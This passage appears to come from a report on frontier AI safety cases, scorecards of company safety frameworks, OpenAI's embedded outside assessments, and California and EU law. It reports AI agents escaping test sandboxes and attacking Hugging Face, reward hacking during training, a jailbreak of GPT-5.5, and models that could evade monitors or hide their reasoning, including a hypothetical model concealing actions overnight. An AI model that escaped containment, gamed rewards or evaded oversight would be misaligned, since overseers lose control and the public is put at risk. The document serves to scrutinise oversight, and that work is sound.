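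The company has since also tightened containment, conceding that it should not have relied on a single layer of defence. It moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added live detection that can block an action and end the test. It also asks outside partners to verify their sandboxes before a test begins and to state clearly what the model may attack.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first but came to welcome them. The blogger found some of the revelations alarming, but had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them. This favourable view assumes that the company is not leaving out the worst.

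### How other industries make a safety case

Anthropic's argument has the form of a safety case, a method that AI developers borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the practice. They are criticizing the research literature on safety cases for AI, not the August report.

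Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. In industries like this, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to reduce the risk, and record their reasons.

Researchers working on AI, by contrast, have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues object that this treats a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. A comparable decision in AI might be to change a model's training so that it learns little about making weapons, or to consider the risks of a new architecture before building it.

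Feakins and colleagues also criticise how researchers construct the arguments. In one published example, a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack is followed directly by test results, with no explanation of why those results support it. Other researchers propose a separate safety case for each stage of development, such as pre-training, but Feakins and colleagues think this would obscure how decisions at one stage affect the next. They also disagree with the suggestion that arguments about a developer's culture and organisation are relevant only for weak models, because more depends on the people running a model when it is more capable and opaque.

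Their broader worry is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made. They don't accuse AI researchers of intending this, and they recognise that much of the testing is rigorous. But AI developers justify using safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries, and that justification no longer applies if developers leave out the methods that made safety cases work there.

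Feakins and colleagues accept that AI is new but think the older lessons are still relevant. One could object that engineers understand why a wing holds, whereas nobody can design a model's tendencies with similar precision, so developers have to rely more on testing the finished product. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training already moves toward the position of Feakins and colleagues.

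The August report addresses some of their objections. Anthropic repeats the assessment every few months, includes models it uses only internally, and draws on evidence from the training process as well as from tests. It also explains how its evidence is supposed to support each claim. The criticism applies most clearly to the parts of Claim 3 where Anthropic infers safety from a lack of observed problems.

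It also applies to how Anthropic handled the faulty training environments. In a traditional safety case, engineers would have recorded reward hacking as a hazard before training began, checked the environments for it, and set a limit on how many flaws they would accept. Anthropic fully reviewed the environments in April, two months after it had to undo part of Mythos Preview's training.

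## How outsiders grade the frameworks and check whether companies keep them

Most outsiders have only what companies publish. Some grade the text of the safety frameworks, and others compare a company's promises with its public record. METR, however, could read parts of Anthropic's risk report that the public cannot, and in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its safety work from inside.

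These checks measure different things. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. The written promise is strong if it names the tests and says what the developer will do about a bad result. The developer keeps the promise by running those tests on time. But keeping it may not make anyone safer, because the tests may miss an ability or the harm may come before release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, a situation OpenAI's framework barely covered, so OpenAI could have kept nearly every promise in the framework and still had the incident.

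### Twelve frameworks on paper

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. SaferAI, which studies how AI companies manage risk, marks how fully a company has spelled out each provision, whereas METR's list of common elements records whether a framework contains it.

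The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Identification:** how the company finds and describes risks.
- **Analysis:** how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- **Treatment:** its safeguards, and how it checks that they work.
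- **Governance:** who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns.

A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion its framework does not mention, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 25 for partial treatment, 50 for moderate, 75 for substantial, 90 for comprehensive and 100 for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" gets a lower mark than "we will". One researcher marked the first three areas and another marked governance. Two more checked all 780 marks for consistency. The team published its reasons for each mark, with quotations.

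| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
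| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18 per cent. This is low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

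A framework that combined the companies' best provisions would score 75 per cent on governance, while the median company scores 20 per cent. Companies could presumably close much of this gap by adopting each other's provisions, without new research. The combined framework would score only 39 per cent on analysis, which suggests that nobody has a good method yet.

Nearly all the frameworks share three weaknesses. The first is that they poorly define risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. SaferAI wants companies to express it as a probability and a severity, but every company scored below 25 per cent on defining it. OpenAI, for example, quantifies severe harm but not its likelihood.

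Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming might reveal new ones, but no company describes a process for finding risks outside its chosen categories.

The third weakness is in safeguards against loss of control, which Stelling and colleagues call "vastly underdeveloped". Companies mostly describe research they hope to do. In a typical framework, the company explains how it will protect its weights from theft, but gives much less detail about what it will do with a model that works against it.

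Independent oversight is rare too. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for risk, and the median score for having one is zero.

### How Meta earned 41 per cent for risk modelling

Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a model could lead to a catastrophe. Meta received the highest mark for it, 41 per cent.

In its framework, Meta commits to developing threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent and to mapping how that outcome could come about. One such outcome is a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows good security practice. Meta describes how the attack might unfold and lists abilities that would make it possible. Most other companies name a danger, such as cyberattacks, without publishing a scenario.

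Meta loses marks because it doesn't give the probability or severity of its scenarios, though no other company does either. No company commits to updating its risk models with what its red teams find, and all of them scored 10 per cent or less on that point.

The scale has no mark of 41 per cent, so the figure must be a weighted average. With invented marks and weights, a company that earned 75 per cent for its scenarios (half the weight), 10 per cent for using red-team results (30 per cent of the weight) and nothing for probabilities (the remaining 20 per cent) would score:

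0.5 × 75 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 40.5 per cent

Identification makes up a quarter of the total score, and risk modelling is only part of it. Meta scored 23 per cent on identification as a whole. Even if risk modelling were all of identification, Meta's 41 per cent for it would add only about ten points to its overall score. A company can therefore lead the industry on one important practice and still have a poor total.

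### What the ranking is worth now

Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind's score is for version 3.0 of its framework, which it replaced in April. OpenAI's is for version 2, which still appears to be in force.

A new grading would probably lower Anthropic's score in some areas and raise it in others. Version 3.0 of its framework removed firm conditions of the kind that earn marks for risk treatment, but it added regular risk reports and some outside review. Google DeepMind has since made misalignment a full part of its framework, but it still has only one paragraph on governance, which was its weakest area.

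The ranking also depends on who does the grading. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. AI Lab Watch considers a company's wider safety work, including its research and its reports on models, whereas SaferAI considers only the framework. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but G42's lead over Meta is small enough that SaferAI's involvement could have affected their order.

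### Did the companies do what they promised?

OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The first is to have people inside and outside the company red-team major public releases for risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. The commitments cover only models more powerful than the best ones available at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

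Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and applied it to what sixteen companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

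A company scores zero here if it has shown the public nothing that would count as keeping the promise. It may still have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. OpenAI's 83 per cent could overstate its compliance, because outsiders may not know how well a company follows the procedures it discloses.

Promises to publish information are the easiest to check. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. xAI's draft framework had also included capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, left the capability thresholds out. A study that checked only the final text would miss this change, because removing a threshold breaks no promise in the final document.

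Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to check. The public knows that Anthropic once finished its evaluations three days late because Anthropic disclosed it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Public documents are not enough to confirm or refute that number.

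Expert testers may be unable to check the final product. After six hours of expert red-teaming, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

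### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, covers both what companies promise and what they do. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute gathered public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire.

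Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C.

The questionnaire can reveal facts that companies have not published, but the institute cannot easily verify the answers. OpenAI, for example, said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs on external tests.

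An overall letter grade also doesn't show whether a company needs someone to enforce its rules or needs better rules. A company could earn the same C by writing a strong framework and ignoring half of it, or by keeping every promise in a weak one.

Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that the index did not account for all of the company's safety work. This is a fair objection to any grade based on disclosure, but the company could answer much of it by disclosing more, as it later did for Gemini 4 Argon.

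### Good grades and safe models

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they can assess whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company could earn a high mark for defining capability thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them, or for committing to outside audits even if its auditors lacked the skill or independence to find problems.

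A framework can also be strict about the wrong things. For example, a framework with higher marks for its release requirements would still not have stopped the Hugging Face agents.

Similarly, a low mark is weak evidence of danger. A company may do more than it writes down, perhaps because its lawyers dislike binding promises, or its models may be capable of less harm. Cohere came last in the SaferAI study partly because it excludes risks such as autonomous replication, arguing that the research on them is immature. That would be a poor reason for a company at the frontier, but excluding these risks matters less for a company whose models are well behind.

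Vague wording may sometimes also be more honest. Williams and Freund defended Anthropic's 2026 policy partly because they doubted the company would ever have kept its old promise to pause. The old promise still deserves the better mark on paper. Stelling and colleagues warn that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

They conclude that the present frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. This seems right, because outsiders who can't predict from the text what a company will do can't easily say afterwards that it did something else. The text becomes more useful if someone can compare it with what happens inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to make this kind of assessment more rigorous.

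### How OpenAI came to admit outside assessors

OpenAI has used outside testers for years. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims and guard against blind spots. The testers usually accessed models through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

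After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site. They were initially given two days and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. They also needed more time, so more permission alone would not have solved this problem.

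On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that a company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but the case for it is weaker when the finding is about a model's tendencies, since the public may be at risk in the meantime.

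OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the four assessors. ITPro reports that the company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

### The four assignments

| Assessor | What it examines | Kind of work | What it can use |
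|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can provoke this, whether models have tried it inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Alignment; the last question is about monitoring | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that tests and monitors may have missed | Alignment; a separate study of monitoring is only preliminarily agreed | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
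| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Alignment | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Alignment and monitoring | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment.

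The assignments suit OpenAI's reliance on alignment and monitoring. If Apollo finds that training rewards subversion, OpenAI has less reason to trust a model with wide access inside the company. Monitoring, the second layer of protection, is also weaker if Apollo finds that monitors could not detect the reasoning behind subversion. Because one team is studying both layers, it may notice whether they would fail together.

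None of the four has containment as its main subject, although OpenAI's sandboxes failed in both July and September. The assessors may learn a lot about whether the safeguards work, but nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this the most important gap.

### Who may publish what

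Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitors were off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs, but if it couldn't access them, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified statement.

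*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce has editorial control over its report, with similar redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because those models may have the widest access to the company's systems, and the public has no other way to test them. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board and will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI declined.

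Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be useful to OpenAI, but it is closer to safety research than to an outside check.

### Employee-like access

METR has said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR's assignment covers one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

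Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She explains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor that receives only the documents it requests has to know in advance what to ask for.

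According to thezvi, three former OpenAI safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, apparently over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They may have a grievance, but they know the company from inside. thezvi worries that their dismissal will discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors.

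OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The dispute escalated in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo can hardly answer its questions about tests and internal use, because they concern what happens after that part of training.

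Altman's pledge is therefore a rare case where outsiders can judge conduct fairly easily. He promised employee-like access, and OpenAI's pilot has so far given less, though the company may still give more in 2027.

Anthropic's pledge is harder to judge because there are no similar terms to compare it with. METR had good access for its November assessment of how AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but the assessment covered only one question and doesn't show that evaluators at Anthropic have the same access as employees.

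### Independence when the company holds the keys

Transluce avoids most financial threats to its independence as an auditor by accepting no payment, only computing power, equipment and a workplace. Goodfire's position is more awkward. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than five billion dollars and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but Goodfire is still not an ordinary outsider if OpenAI might want to buy it.

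OpenAI also has influence beyond payment. It approves Transluce's staff, chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and agrees the scope of each assignment. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones concludes from such terms that the assessments are not truly independent. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors have published most of the terms the magazine objects to.

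A developer can influence an assessment more by choosing what the assessor sees than by editing the assessor's report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of a developer's fifty training runs have a serious fault. An assessor who examines ten runs at random has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one faulty run, compared with 10 per cent for an assessor who examines one at random. If the developer chooses the run, the chance depends on what the developer knows and wants, and a clean result is little evidence about the other forty-nine. OpenAI's choice of its largest run for METR is sensible, since that run probably matters most, but METR's findings will still apply mainly to that run.

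OpenAI has good reasons for some of its restrictions. Outsiders with free access to code, models and internal messages could leak secrets, and a company that guards its weights against spies has to screen the people it lets in. But a company with something to hide could ask for the same restrictions and give the same reasons.

The right to describe restrictions is the best protection the assessors have obtained. It is a clear improvement on METR's June evaluation, when the whole post needed OpenAI's approval. If Transluce reports that OpenAI refused access to certain tests, readers can trust its conclusions on that subject less, and the refusal does OpenAI some harm. Transluce can also take a disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to oversee management.

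An assessor may also hold back because it wants to be invited again. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and METR's study of monitoring still needs OpenAI's agreement. Even an honest team can soften a sentence or drop a difficult request without thinking of it as a concession. Legally required audits could reduce this pressure if the auditor's access did not depend on the company's goodwill.

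## Safety frameworks under law: California, the European Union and proposed federal rules

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which no law had required it to make. By then, California required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union had similar rules. Legislators largely adopted a format that companies had invented. They made the document compulsory, but companies still choose most of its content, including their own thresholds and how much risk to accept.

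### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group to study how to govern AI. In 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law firm Jenner & Block calls it the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

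SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model, or begun to train one, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. A large developer's framework must describe how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them
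- chooses safeguards, and checks that they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protects the weights of unreleased models
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages the risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- applies recognised standards, makes sure that staff follow the framework, and keeps it up to date

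The list closely resembles the elements METR had counted in voluntary frameworks. SB 53 does not specify where a threshold should be or how strong a safeguard must be.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

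The most important provision legally requires a large developer to follow its own framework. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, has promised to run a control evaluation before giving any new model access to the company's code. Skipping the evaluation would then break the law even if nothing went wrong, though it would have been legal without the promise. The developer may withdraw the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Because promises create legal risk, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise as little as possible.

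Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All but one kind of reportable incident involve actual injury or catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Heron hid its actions from a monitor overnight, its developer might have to report the incident even if nobody was hurt.

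The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to report an incident or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

### An early dispute over the duty to comply

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The dispute was about when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, which its wording leaves unclear. Under SB 53, that ambiguity could now cost the company money.

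The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it believed it was complying. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies put on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign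 must show in some other way that it meets its obligations under the act.

A company that signs the Code must write and implement a framework. The framework must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the company's models have not reached, and estimate when they will reach it. It must also explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not develop, release or use the model until it has dealt with the problem. SB 53 has no such condition, but under both, the company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

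| | SB 53 | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No fixed figure; weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control always count as risks to assess |
| Outside assessment | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Independent evaluators required, with exceptions |
| What the regulator sees | The published framework, plus summaries of risk from internal use | The framework and the report on each model, largely unredacted |
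| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. A company with annual revenue of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to fine it a similar amount.

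New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory independent audits. These could fill a gap in SB 53, because California can find out whether a company has followed its framework only through the company's own reports, employees who come forward, or an investigation.

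### Loss of control, internal use and alignment

California and the EU both treat loss of control as a risk that a framework must address. California's rules are clearer about internal deployment. A large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and these would cover a model it never releases. The EU's rules apply to the whole life of a model, including development, but they depend on the developer putting the model on the European market, so they are harder to apply to a research model that stays inside an American company.

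Neither requires alignment in its own right. SB 53 refers to "mitigations" without distinguishing between making a model safer and restraining it better. Its closest reference to misalignment is the passage about models that get around oversight, which concerns control. A company could presumably comply by relying on alignment alone or control alone, as long as its framework described that choice and the company followed the framework.

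The EU Code comes closer. It lists misalignment with human intent and values among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, so a company that signs has to consider whether its model is aligned. Its examples of safeguards include changing a model's behaviour and defending against models that could undermine other safeguards. But the Code sets no standard for alignment and does not require a company to show that the two kinds of protection would not fail together.

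This restraint is understandable because nobody can yet certify that a model is aligned. A legal duty to build aligned models might lead developers to submit confident assurances instead of better evidence. They would find it easier to comply honestly with a duty to report what alignment tests found and how often the model recognised them as tests.

### Why companies now keep two documents

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI wants to be free to develop that framework without being tied to legal definitions or fixed amounts of computing power.

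| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Covered, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Loss of control | Related abilities studied without thresholds; self-improvement tracked separately | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement |
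| A model at the highest level for cyberattacks | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |

Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the legal document has tiers for loss of control. It also covers smaller disasters. At Tier 2, a model performs complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by a monitor that reads its reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. Like Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth, these tiers measure a model's ability to evade oversight, not its tendency to do so.

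The legal document covers less of what happens inside the company. OpenAI applies its processes to released models and "in some cases internally", where a model might circumvent oversight. This follows SB 53's wording on internal use fairly closely. It is unclear whether the document would cover a research model in a test, like the main one in the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic also keeps two documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and AI sabotage and loss of control. The scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so here too the legal document covers a subject that the voluntary one leaves out. The scaling policy contains the most ambitious material,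 such as the Roadmap's goals and Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

### The halt that is missing from the legal text

The last row of the table above shows a promise that OpenAI makes voluntarily but not in its legal framework. The description of Tier 3 for cyberattacks nearly matches that of the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework.

Yet even at Tier 3, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This implies that an unacceptable risk would stop development, but the company makes that judgement, whereas the voluntary halt is supposed to follow automatically from the rating.

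When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, outsiders could reasonably ask whether the company had kept its promise to halt. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, and OpenAI has designated the other document as that framework. So even if OpenAI broke its promise, it may not have violated that requirement.

California could still make a case against OpenAI, because the company writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the legal one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on deployment decisions. The state could also argue that a public promise to halt was misleading if OpenAI did not intend to keep it. These arguments are harder to win than a claim that the company broke a binding rule.

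Separating the documents is reasonable because companies would probably remove their more ambitious promises if every sentence in a safety framework could lead to a fine. SB 53 gives them an incentive to do so. Having two documents lets companies keep making those promises, but the public can't assume that a promise is legally binding merely because the law requires the company to have a framework.

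### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

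The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law concerns public nuisances, which are activities that harm a community or a considerable number of people.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state claims that OpenAI misled the public. The company had given assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI instead knowingly removed safeguards during testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

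The public nuisance claim is about the danger itself, since an escaped agent could put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk. The state argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California considers this potential harm greater than the social value of unsafe testing.

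The older laws suit this case better in some ways. An attack by agents without human oversight is the sort of conduct SB 53 describes, but nothing suggests that this one caused close to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The state can bring a nuisance claim without showing that the risk was that large or that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. But neither law defines adequate safeguards for testing AI. A judge would have to decide what was adequate with little technical guidance, and other developers would not know in advance what they had to do.

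The figure of 80 known incidents in Bonta's statement, reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, comes from OpenAI. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that the company recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

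Not all of the 80 cases were cyberattacks, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed them all. "Lost control" here seems to mean that containment failed, not that people could no longer switch the agents off. Still, a company that contains its agents poorly dozens of times has little basis for claiming that a sandbox will hold a more capable model.

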